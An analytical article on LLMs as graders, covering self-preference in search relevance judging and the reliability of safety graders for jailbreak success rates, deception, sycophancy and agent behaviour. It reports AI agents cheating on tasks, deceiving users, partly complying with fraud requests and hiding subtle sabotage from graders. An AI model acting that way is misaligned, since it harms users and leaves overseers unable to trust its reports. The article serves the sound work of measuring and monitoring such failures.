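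A grader of AI answers also has an advantage over a fixed key, because it reads each new answer and may recognize a good one that it could not have written. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) is a study of favouritism, but it also provides a rough test of this. Each judging model chose between two answers to questions it had got wrong. One answer was correct, and the other was either the judge's own wrong answer or one from a third model.

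When the wrong choice came from a third model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B gave the correct choice a probability of about 84% on programming tasks but only 57% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Guessing would give 50%. The test used only 45 programming tasks and 50 MMLU questions, and the model is now old. Still, it makes sense that a grader can often recognize a working program but not a fact it hasn't learned.

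Soboroff's prediction about newer models doesn't always hold for this kind of grading. In the ProactBench test described earlier, GPT-5.4 ranked the newer GPT-5.5 first on recovery.

### Giving the grader an advantage

An evaluator can also give the grader information that the systems lack. Soboroff accepts a model as judge if it has privileged information, such as human judgments on the test topics. A reference answer works similarly. The grader only has to compare the system's answer with it, so the evaluation is limited by the knowledge of whoever wrote the reference. For a computer program, the grader can run tests, whose results don't depend on how well the grader writes code. But a program can pass all the tests and still fail in a case that the test writer didn't think of.

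*Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* presents a practical version of Soboroff's exception. With only 128 human judgments per topic, the small models described earlier made comparisons fairer than treating unjudged documents as irrelevant did. However, the experiments covered only topics with many relevant documents, and every new topic needs its own human judgments.

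Faggioli and colleagues object to relying on extra information. If people have to supply it, the evaluation still depends on people, and if a machine can collect it, a competing system can too. This is a good objection to fully automatic judging, but not to having people write reference answers once and a model apply them many times.

They also consider a grader that is too slow and expensive to use as a search engine. This safeguard fails once somebody uses the grader to re-rank a short list, as in Clarke and Dietz's simulation. Having the grader write out its reasoning before it answers isn't a dependable remedy either. Roytburg and colleagues found that this reduced favouritism in some cases but seemed to increase it in Qwen models.

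Even small, checkable questions may not remove the problem. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found models still favoured their own answers when applying yes/no criteria that were supposed to be objective.

### Search judges and their relatives

*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) points out that warnings about circularity were common, but few researchers had measured it. Balog, Metzler and Qin made an early attempt in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025). They re-ranked the same search results with several language models. They also made "oracle" rankings by sorting the results according to TREC's human judgments and then swapping a few good results with bad ones. They then had versions of Google's Gemini judge everything.

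On the 2019 topics, human judgments gave the perfect oracle an nDCG of 0.892 and the best ranker, which used Gemini 1.5 Flash, 0.747. Judgments by a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reversed the order, with 0.864 for the oracle and 0.947 for the ranker. Under the model's judgments, the other oracles that Balog and colleagues highlight also scored below all the rankers built on language models. The researchers call this a clear and substantial bias.

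That conclusion goes somewhat too far. The oracles came from the same human judgments that scored them, so the perfect oracle was bound to win. It would score lower with any other judge, including a second person. When Parry and colleagues treated new human annotators as search systems, the annotators scored only about as well as the best automatic systems. A fairer test would have had new people judge the oracles and the rankers.

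A smaller result in the same paper is more convincing. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored a ranker based on Gemini 1.5 Flash significantly higher than a similar ranker based on another Google model, FLAN-UL2, on both the 2019 and 2020 topics. Under human judgments, the two rankers didn't differ significantly in either year, and the FLAN-UL2 ranker scored slightly higher in 2020 (0.718 to 0.699). Neither ranker's results came from the judge's labels, so neither had the oracles' built-in advantage.

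Balog and colleagues found no sign that the judge graded AI-written text more favorably. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs, and the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave the rewrites slightly lower grades, if anything. In this case the judge seems to have used criteria for relevance similar to the ranker's, rather than favoring AI-written prose.

### Favouritism or a better answer

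When AI models write the answers, a model may rank its own answer first because it really is the best. Ansari and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked while treating patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the bias is

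$$D = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_k - r_j$$

where $r_j$ is the rank from the model that wrote the answer and $r_k$ is the rank from another judge. If a model ranks its own answer second and the others put it fourth on average, $D$ is 2.

All eight models favoured their own answers, even those whose answers were among the weakest, and the average bias was 1.22 places. The bias remained when the scoring rubric was left out, and revealing who had written each answer reduced it by 0.09 places. In 200 simulated patient consultations, the bias was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

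(The figure of 1.22 slightly exaggerates how far a typical judge moves its own answer. A judge that moves its answer up by $x$ places pushes the seven others down by $x/7$ on average. If all eight judges do this, $D$ is $x + x/7$, so $x$ is about 1.07.)

The outside judges were other models, so the study shows that a model judges its own answers differently than its competitors do, but not which judgment is right. Physicians' rankings of a sample of the answers would help. Still, it's unlikely that each of the eight models correctly identified strengths in its own answers that the other seven missed.

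Other studies find less favouritism once they account for answer quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a model with good answers deserves high scores, so it measures bias as the judge's score for its own answer minus a "gold" judgment. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) shows why this is necessary. Of its ten judges, Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its scores for its own choices and others' choices, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's choices among the best. After adjusting for this and for two judges with inflated scores, the study found no significant self-preference overall, though the judges varied a lot.

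Roytburg and colleagues correct instead for cases where a judge chooses its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell which answer is right. They subtract how strongly the judge favours a third model's wrong answer to the same question. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 62%, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers, so only the 19-point difference counts as self-preference. Over 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline. On news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's.

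This figure and the result from Ansari and colleagues are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose two models learned the same wrong dose for a drug. Each will write that dose in its answers and accept it when grading the other's. Roytburg and colleagues' method counts this as ordinary error, because the judge would accept the wrong dose from any model. But if a third model gives the right dose, the judge will rank it too low. An evaluator who wants a fair leaderboard has to worry about all shared errors, while someone studying whether models recognize and favour their own work needs the narrower figure.

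Removing a model's grades of its own answers is therefore not enough. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies judges' preference for models from their own family, using judges that never score their own output. It also cites research in which judges favoured models that behave like them. In ProactBench, GPT-5.5's lead was much larger with the grader from its own family than with the other two graders, though that difference alone doesn't show which grader was right. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one model family for grading, but warn that different families learn from much of the same text. A panel of model graders is another option, but it has the same weakness if its members share errors.

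### Generous grades and the reasons behind them

Even a grader that is unrelated to the systems may score them too high. In the TREC 2024 data, UMBRELA rated an average of about 225 passages per topic as at least somewhat related to the query, compared with 157 for NIST's assessors. It rated a passage about recycling batteries and light bulbs perfectly relevant to a question about disposing of electronic devices, while the assessor rated it irrelevant. The assessors weren't always right, either. On a question about cancer rates on "the east coast", an assessor gave the top rating to a passage about people of Eastern European descent, and Upadhyay and colleagues side with UMBRELA.

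If a grader is equally generous to every system, the error is shared, so it raises scores but doesn't change rankings. On the 2019 topics that Balog and colleagues used, the word-matching formula BM25 scored 0.51 when people judged its results and 0.71 when Gemini 1.5 Pro did.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four small open models on two TREC collections with grades from 0 to 3. The models graded 45 to 67% of passages higher than people had and only 5 to 12% lower. Their confidence was about as high when they wrongly accepted a passage as when they were right, so an evaluator can't find these errors by looking for low confidence. Shortening a passage also tended to lower its grade, even when the meaning stayed the same.

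When Yu and colleagues had the models compare two passages instead, swapping their order changed the verdict on 24 to 45% of pairs. When a model chose the same passage both times, it agreed with the human grades 85 to 93% of the time. So these models could often tell a good passage from a bad one, but they missed many differences that people saw.

Generosity isn't universal among model graders. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-3.5 called 2,695 passages relevant and the assessors called 3,427 relevant. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, likewise found that one model accepted too much and two others too little. They used Wikipedia articles in which human assessors had highlighted every relevant passage:

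| Model | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant but highly ranked articles accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90–94% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61–72% | 20–22% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57–64% | 17–19% |

Saha and colleagues used the highlighting to check whether the models were right for the right reasons. They gave the models relevant articles and asked them to mark the relevant text. On one of the two collections, Llama marked more than half of the article in 81% of cases, so it included most of what people had marked. GPT-4.1-mini was more selective, but people had marked only 53 to 62% of the text it selected. Both models did worse when the relevant text was scattered over several passages, and precision tended to be low when that text was a small part of a long article. Two people would also highlight somewhat different sentences, so model error doesn't explain all of this gap.

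A grader that judges articles for the wrong reasons may still work in a test of today's systems. If an article that discusses a subject at length usually contains the answer, a grader that checks only the subject will mostly be right. It will start to fail when a new system returns long, on-topic articles without the answer, or finds the answer in one sentence of an article about something else. A high tau on older systems would not reveal this weakness.

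### What remains in dispute

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Dietz's co-authors include Clarke as well as Nick Craswell, who co-wrote the TREC 2024 study. Dietz and colleagues advise against using a grader if the same or a closely related procedure may be part of the system under test. They also recommend checking agreement on individual labels as well as on rankings, and warn that a grader that could identify the best past systems may not identify the best future ones.

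Clarke and Dietz accept that UMBRELA's overall ranking is close to the human one and that the grader is useful as part of a search system. Soboroff accepts that machine labels can serve as rough training data, and suggests that a model could be used to check for assessors' mistakes. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that they had no second human assessor to compare with, and their claim covers only the average performance of whole runs.

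Researchers still disagree about whether machine judgments alone can be the answer key for a reusable test collection. Upadhyay and colleagues say their results validate using models in TREC-style evaluations. Clarke and Dietz reply that only people can supply a gold standard, because only people can say whether information was useful to them. No correlation between machine and human judgments can settle that point, but it matters less when a question has a checkable answer than when the question is which page a searcher would find helpful.

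The sides also differ on whether to keep people involved in routine judging. The TREC 2024 study found no clear benefit, while Balog and colleagues want models to make better use of assessors' limited time without replacing them. An experiment could settle much of this disagreement by having two separate human teams and a model judge the same large set of topics. The systems being judged would include several strong ones, some that contain the grader model and some that don't. The case for replacing assessors in such comparisons would be much stronger if the model's ranking of the top systems differed from each team's no more than the teams' rankings differed from each other, and if the model did not favour the systems that contained it.

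## Safety grading and the need for true rates

A model grader could rank the best systems as well as a second human team and still leave many safety questions unanswered. A decision to release a model may depend on how often it fails, whether it ever fails in some rare and serious way, or what it did in one particular transcript. Averaging doesn't make the grader reliable for any of these. Grading errors shared across systems cancel when the systems are compared, but they distort each system's failure rate, and a rare failure barely changes an average over thousands of outputs.

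### What a release decision depends on

Developers publish both safety comparisons between models and estimated rates of policy compliance. OpenAI writes in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model responds more safely to challenging requests than GPT-5.6 Sol. For the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would not violate its harassment policy. That is about 4.7 violations per 10,000 outputs, and the last decimal place represents one output in a million. If a grader produced this estimate and wrongly flagged one acceptable output in 10,000, false alarms would make up about a fifth of the reported violations.

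Error rates also depend on the choice of prompts. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI built tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. Such tests can measure progress from one model to the next, but not how often users will encounter a failure.

Risk can rise even when the failure rate falls. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as calling the model its best-aligned release to date and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. If misbehaviour becomes half as common but each case does five times the harm, the expected harm is two and a half times as great.

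A few incidents sometimes matter more than any average. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk for Claude Fable 5.1 from "very low" to "low" because disclosures about model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Conversely, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

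When an event is rare, a grader's false alarms can also outnumber its correct flags. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users show such signs, and that a grader catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 1,350 users correctly and 9,985 wrongly. The measured rate is therefore 1.1% instead of 0.15%, and only 12% of the flags are right. If the true number then halves, the number of flags falls by only 6%, so false alarms can also hide a real improvement.

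### Eight graders and the same responses

Safety teams often try to provoke a model into harmful output and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader counts as successful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on such tests. Only five developed their own definition of harm, 23 gave none, and 18 left the definition to the grader model.

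Wan and colleagues then ran eight graders from this literature on the same responses from two older open models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. The first author labelled 1,040 of the responses and judged 48 (4.6%) harmful. Because one person made these labels using one written criterion, the team treats them as a reference rather than the truth.

The eight graders were unanimous on 89% of the responses, passing 918 and flagging 10. They split on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 failures the test was meant to find.

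The published counts of misses and false flags give the following totals for four of the graders:

| Grader | Failures found (of 48) | False flags | Total flags | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 68 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta's safety classifier) | 45 | 20 | 65 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 33 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation (a filter for harmful text) | 13 | 45 | 58 | 5.6% |

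Of these four, OpenAI Moderation reported the rate closest to the human 4.6%, but it was by far the worst grader. It missed 35 failures and flagged 45 responses that humans had passed, so the errors nearly cancelled out even though only 13 of its 58 flags were right. It agreed with the human labels on 92% of responses, less than the 95% it would have reached by passing everything, and its kappa was 0.21. Llama Guard 3 found all but three of the failures, yet the rate it reported was further from the human one. Evaluators therefore need to check a grader by comparing its verdicts with human verdicts on the same items, rather than comparing totals.

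The cutoff for counting a score as a failure can change the failure rate even when the scores stay the same. One grader scored each response from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as failures gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s, as some published studies do, gave 1.3%. Under a rule that allowed at most 2%, the two cutoffs would lead to opposite decisions. The lower cutoff flagged 48 responses, exactly the human total, but its kappa of 0.65 implies that about 16 of those flags were wrong and that the grader missed about 16 real failures. A different grader, which scored from 0 to 10, gave 5.6 to 6.2% whatever the cutoff, because nearly all its scores were at one end of the scale or the other.

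Comparisons held up when the difference was large. Wan and colleagues used two methods of attack, and every grader found that one succeeded far more often than the other, although on Llama-3 the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. The order of the two models was less secure. The human labels gave 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3, which is no significant difference. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, and OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. A researcher with the first grader could conclude that Llama-3 is safer, and a researcher with the second that it is less safe. (Only the second gap stayed significant after a correction for multiple tests, and the other six graders put the models within a point of each other.)

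These reversals look like style errors. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 failures, and 14 of those 16 were responses to requests for misinformation such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation, which is given the response without the prompt, wrongly flagged 34 of Llama-3's responses. Of those, 32 were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. This grader will wrongly flag a model that names what it is refusing to do more often than one that simply says no.

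Some of the disagreement was about what counts as harm. Llama-3 once responded to a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, which two graders flagged for violence and two others treated as parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish whether the model did what the prompt asked from whether the output could hurt anyone. Their criterion counts instructions for weapons or hacking as failures even if the steps wouldn't work, but counts fake news only if it could plausibly do harm. Another team could reasonably use a different criterion and get a different failure rate, even if both teams graded perfectly. A failure rate is therefore true only relative to a criterion, and readers need to know the criterion, the grader's version and instructions, and the cutoff before they can use it.

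### Graders outside their test conditions

Developers usually validate a safety grader on a fixed set of outputs, but other people then use it on new models and new kinds of test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how this affects accuracy, using outputs from four open models under five types of safety test. People labelled 6,642 of the responses that one grader, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, and confirmed that 1,437 (22%) were.

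The researchers then tested four other graders on 2,746 of these responses, half of which were harmful according to the human labels. Average accuracy was under 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the responses. On answers to plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma, a larger Google model. Changing the cutoff didn't help much, so the graders were not simply too strict or too lenient.

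The paper concludes that graders perform only slightly better than a coin flip, but they were tested only on responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged. That set left out the obvious refusals, which graders handle well. An exact copy of StrongREJECT would flag everything in the balanced set and score 50%, even if it were right about 99% of all outputs. The result still matters for failure rates, because a failure rate is the share of responses flagged. A flag from one of these graders is weak evidence of harm, and a second grader's opinion adds little.

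To see how much false alarms inflated published rates, the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that people had confirmed. In one comparison, the method that had looked most successful against a model became the least successful. The adjustment corrects only for false alarms, and nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT did not flag, so the true rates may be higher than the adjusted ones.

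Repeated attempts make false alarms much worse, because many tests count a prompt as a failure if the grader flags any response to it. Suppose that a grader wrongly flags one acceptable response in 1,000. A perfectly safe model would then get a failure rate of 0.1% with one attempt per prompt and 63% with 1,000 attempts. Two equally safe models will get very different rates if one is tested with many more attempts per prompt. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each prompt instead of stopping at the first.

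On some types of request, the graders were almost unanimous but disagreed with people, so a vote would not have helped. When all the other graders were wrong about a response, the remaining one was right as little as 17% of the time, far below its usual accuracy.

The researchers also built a more dependable test by keeping only the 41 of 100 request types that graders judged most accurately, which raised average accuracy to 70%. Some of the gain may be luck, since they used the same data to choose the request types and to measure accuracy on them. The smaller test also leaves out the harms that graders find hard to recognize, so a low failure rate on it is weak evidence that a model avoids those harms.

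### Advice is harder to grade than violence

Refusal is a poor standard for many questions about money, medicine or law, where an answer can be useful and still unsafe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compares six models' grades for 300 English answers on subjects such as credit, visas and hiring, and for 56 answers to requests involving violence and other overt harms. The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two graders. When the models judged whether answers were safe or unsafe, alpha was 0.60 for overt harms and -0.04, slightly worse than chance, for advice.

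Without human labels, these figures don't show how often any grader was right, but they do show that the reported safety of the advice could depend largely on the choice of grader. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the answers unsafe, explaining that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other graders mostly called them safe. Reading the answers more carefully wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about policy.

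The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two subjects. The model that wrote the answers mostly refused the violent requests, and recognizing a refusal is easy. A fairer test would include answers that partly comply with violent requests.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts and found that it also often overlooked missing warnings, for example when an answer predicted someone's credit score as if it were a fact. In one case it judged an English answer safe but the Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning, even though the English version lacked it too. A rubric that names the required warning would probably help, if its author knows which warnings matter.

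### Grading conversations and actions

A grader often has to read a whole transcript to judge deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Developers already rely on AI models to do this. Anthropic says it has used a tool called Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. One model simulates situations that might provoke misbehaviour, and another scores the transcripts. According to Anthropic, the most concerning transcripts then go to people. If the grader underestimates how concerning a transcript is, perhaps nobody will read it.

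Researchers have checked similar graders against human judgments, mostly on small samples. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) looks for undesirable patterns in a model's responses. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) studies how instructions to pursue profit affect a model's behavior, and *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests whether AI agents lie when their incentives conflict.

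| Test | Items labelled by people | Kappa, people with people | Kappa, grader with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 90 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| *The Profit Alignment Problem* | 100 | 0.56 | 0.55 with one person, 0.82 with the other |
| *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* | 60 | (consensus labels) | 0.82 |

In the middle row, the same graders judged the same 100 items, but they look mediocre when scored against one person's labels and very good when scored against another's.

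To pass the deception test, a grader had to reach a kappa of 0.70, with people rejecting at most 15% of its findings of deception, on two separate sets of 30 items. Only two candidates passed. The standard was set in advance, which is better than choosing a grader and then looking for a flattering statistic, but 30 items is a small sample. If lies and honest answers are equally common, one changed verdict moves kappa by about 0.07.

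Testing a grader on fresh items is worthwhile because its agreement with people can be lower on them. *FIGS* (2026) grades sycophancy over whole conversations. Its grader's kappa with people was 0.75 on the validation set but 0.63 on conversations held back for a final test. The kappa between people was 0.60.

A grader can also agree with people about the order of transcripts while getting the rate wrong. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that measures how often a model shows a chosen behaviour. A grader scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the reported rate is the share that score 7 or more. On 40 hand-labelled transcripts, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and the next best grader had 0.75. But a grader that scored everything two points too low would still have a perfect correlation, and it would miss every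 transcript that deserved a 7 or an 8. Gupta and colleagues also compared scores in three bands and found the best agreement at the two ends of the scale.

They acknowledge that nobody knows how common these behaviours really are. The measured rates of self-preference in four Claude models changed with the number of examples, the length of the conversation and the effort of the model running the test. Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate in nearly every version of the test, while the order of the others was less stable. The finding that Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate is therefore much more reliable than any single percentage.

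Even perfect grading would give only the rate in the audit, not the rate in ordinary use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), 4.6% of Petri transcripts passed as real coding sessions, rising to 32.8% when the auditor had real instructions, tools and code to work with. The rate of cheating on the tasks did not change significantly. That is mildly reassuring, though most of the transcripts were still recognizable as tests.

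The largest institutional check had less encouraging results. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and government offices from several countries. Two AI agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and some tasks invited fraud or leaks of private information. People and two model graders then judged whether each agent had acted safely. Depending on the language, one grader disagreed with people on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other on 23 to 41%.

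The larger agent was safer in all nine languages according to the human labels, with pass rates of 33 to 57%, compared with 14 to 35% for the smaller one. The two graders were usually more lenient than people, though both were stricter in Mandarin. They once treated a request to move money from stolen accounts as harmless. They also tended to pass agents that had started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, which people counted as partial compliance. If a grader disagreed with people on 20% of tasks, always by passing what they had failed, it would turn a pass rate of 40% into 60%.

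The pass rates need careful reading even when people do the grading. An agent failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't complete one, so not every failure was dangerous. The institutes ran each test once and found some tasks ambiguous, such as sending a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. They recommend agreeing beforehand on what counts as a pass. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which covers a companion exercise on conversations, recommends trying different grader models, wordings and languages before trusting the verdicts.

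### When people can't see the failure

All these checks treat human labels as correct, which works only if people can recognize the failure. Suppose 20 of 200 transcripts contain subtle sabotage, human readers notice 5 of them, and a model grader flags the same 5. Kappa is 1, and both sets of labels give a failure rate of 2.5% when the true rate is 10%.

Human graders have particular trouble when someone has hidden the problem. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models help with research misconduct, three people labelled 997 responses. They agreed very well overall (kappa 0.88), but agreement was lowest on covert requests, both among people and between people and model graders. Graders' knowledge also matters. Wan and colleagues found that an annotator who can program can judge whether code would work but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

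Checking transcripts carefully takes a long time. For *LH-Deception* (2025), an expert spent three hours checking one 16-round transcript and agreed with the model grader on 15 of the rounds. At that pace, 100 transcripts would take 300 hours. The one disagreement, which more time might not have settled, was over a threshold that the AI had proposed without a source. The grader labeled it a falsification, while the expert considered it a harmless suggestion.

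Graders of deception may have no certain answer to check against. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a model grader matched the majority of human annotators with 94% precision and 89% recall on deceptive responses. The comparison left out responses that people had labelled "unclear", which are presumably the hardest. *Confidently Deceptive* warns that agreement between graders is not accuracy, because these responses have no true label.

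Human and model graders may also fail the same transcript for different reasons. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), 50 people rated how models behaved under pressure. Their average scores correlated at 0.84 with the model grader's, but the people and the grader agreed only 70% of the time on whether a model had passed, failed or fallen in between. They barely agreed on which failure they had seen, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A developer deciding what to fix would get different answers from the people and the grader.

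Experts don't necessarily supply a common standard. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to mental health messages on eight factors. Reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect and researchers often treat 0.40 as the minimum. It was worst on suicide and self-harm and best on ADHD, so the experts agreed least where a mistake could do the most damage. (OpenAI's clinicians did better, agreeing on 71 to 77% of responses to sensitive conversations, but they only had to say whether each response was desirable.)

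Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists were applying different principles. One put immediate safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Three people are too few to show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists. Averaging their ratings is a poor solution, though. If one gives a response 1 out of 5 and another gives it 5, the average is 3, a rating neither of them believes is right. A model grader that learned to predict such averages might match them quite well without applying any expert's standard.

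An evaluator can report a failure rate for each defensible standard. A model might fail 1% of the time by the most lenient expert's standard and 3% by the strictest expert's. If the release rule allows 5%, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If it allows 2%, somebody has to choose a standard and defend the choice. The same approach suits safety labels that differ with raters' backgrounds.

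For failures that people overlook, better information helps more than a larger panel. The annotators in the deception test received the relevant policy facts with each dialogue, so they could check what the agent had said. Evaluators can also plant a failure and see whether the grader finds it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* proposes this as a way to test audits. Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd behaviours and hid the instructions from the grader. For nine of the ten behaviours, their tool distinguished the instructed models from the ordinary ones. For the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

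A check that uses planted failures doesn't depend on human agreement, because the evaluator knows which failures are there. But it covers only the failures that someone thought to plant, and a behaviour that a model shows when instructed to may be easier to spot than one that emerges in training.

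## Correcting for grader error

An evaluator who knows how often a grader errs can remove some of the error from the results, and can estimate that rate by getting second grades for only some of the items. Search researchers showed that a small sample of second grades can be enough to estimate how disagreement between graders affects every system's score.

### Judging a sample twice

TREC's legal track, which tested searches for documents in lawsuits, let competing teams appeal judgments they thought were wrong, and an expert responsible for the topic made the final decision. Appeals correct only the errors that a team notices and contests. *Assessor error in stratified evaluation* (Webber, Oard and colleagues, 2010) proposed that the expert check a sample of the judgments instead, which also gives an estimate of the assessors' error rates.

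*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) applies the idea to Voorhees's TREC-4 data, in which other assessors had re-judged many of the documents. For each topic, it uses the second judgments on only 20 documents the first assessor had judged relevant and 20 judged not relevant. It uses these to estimate how likely the second assessor is to overturn any of the first assessor's judgments in the pool. It then generates 1,000 plausible sets of second judgments and scores 33 systems with each.

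The study tested two models of disagreement. In the first, the chance that a judgment is overturned depends only on the topic and on whether the document was judged relevant. In the second, the chance depends on how highly the systems ranked the document. The table compares the resulting scores with those from the second assessor's real judgments.

| Model of disagreement | Second verdicts used | Typical error in a system's score | Kendall's tau |
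|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for all | All available | 0.114 | 0.92 |
| Same chance for all | 40 per topic | 0.162 | 0.78 |
| Chance depends on rank | All available | 0.015 | 0.87 |
| Chance depends on rank | 40 per topic | 0.018 | 0.87 |

With the rank-based model, 40 verdicts per topic from second assessors were almost as good as a full set. Second assessors nearly always confirmed relevant documents that many systems had ranked highly, but they overturned about half of those ranked low. A model that ignores rank cut most scores to half or less of their true value, probably because it scatters false relevant documents deep in the pool, where no system gets much credit for them. But the rank-based model is biased towards documents that many systems return, and therefore towards systems that resemble the others.

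For about a tenth of system pairs, allowing for a change of assessor altered whether the difference between the two systems was statistically significant. The changes went in both directions, and according to the study, imperfections in its simulation may have caused some of them.

The same study also corrects the overlaps of 0.42 and 0.49 between TREC assessors given earlier. They came from a sample that included 91% of the relevant documents but only 14% of the irrelevant ones. Weighting the sample to represent the whole pool lowers them to 0.30 and 0.35. An evaluator who has people recheck a larger share of the flagged outputs than of the passed ones needs to weight the results the same way.

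### A formula for the true rate

For a failure rate, the correction is a short piece of algebra. Sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of true failures that a grader flags, and specificity, $Sp$, is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. If the true failure rate is $\pi$, the grader's flags consist of the failures it catches plus the acceptable outputs it wrongly flags:

$$p = Se\,\pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi)$$

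Here $p$ is the failure rate that the grader reports. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments* (Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues, 2018) derived it for search engines, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model graders. The formula's denominator is zero if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. Such a grader flags the same share of acceptable outputs as of failures, so its verdicts don't help distinguish between them.

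Suppose that a grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, and that the true failure rate is 1%. The grader flags 0.80% of outputs correctly and 1.98% wrongly, so it reports 2.78%. With the right error rates, the formula recovers the true 1%. With slightly wrong ones, it may not:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.00% |
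| 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.15% |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.89% |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 2.25% |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | -0.29% |

A ten-point error in sensitivity barely changes the estimate, but a one-point error in specificity more than doubles it or pushes it below zero. Because 99% of the outputs are acceptable, one extra point of false alarms among them adds about as many flagged outputs as there are real failures.

Estimating specificity that precisely takes a lot of reading. Checking the grader on 300 acceptable outputs leaves an uncertainty of about ±2 percentage points in the corrected rate, according to the standard-error formula from Goldberg and colleagues. Narrowing it to ±0.5 points requires checking about 4,900. But people could estimate the rate to within ±0.5 points without the grader by reading 1,500 random outputs and counting the failures. So for rare failures, the correction saves work only if the evaluator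 can measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them for many models.

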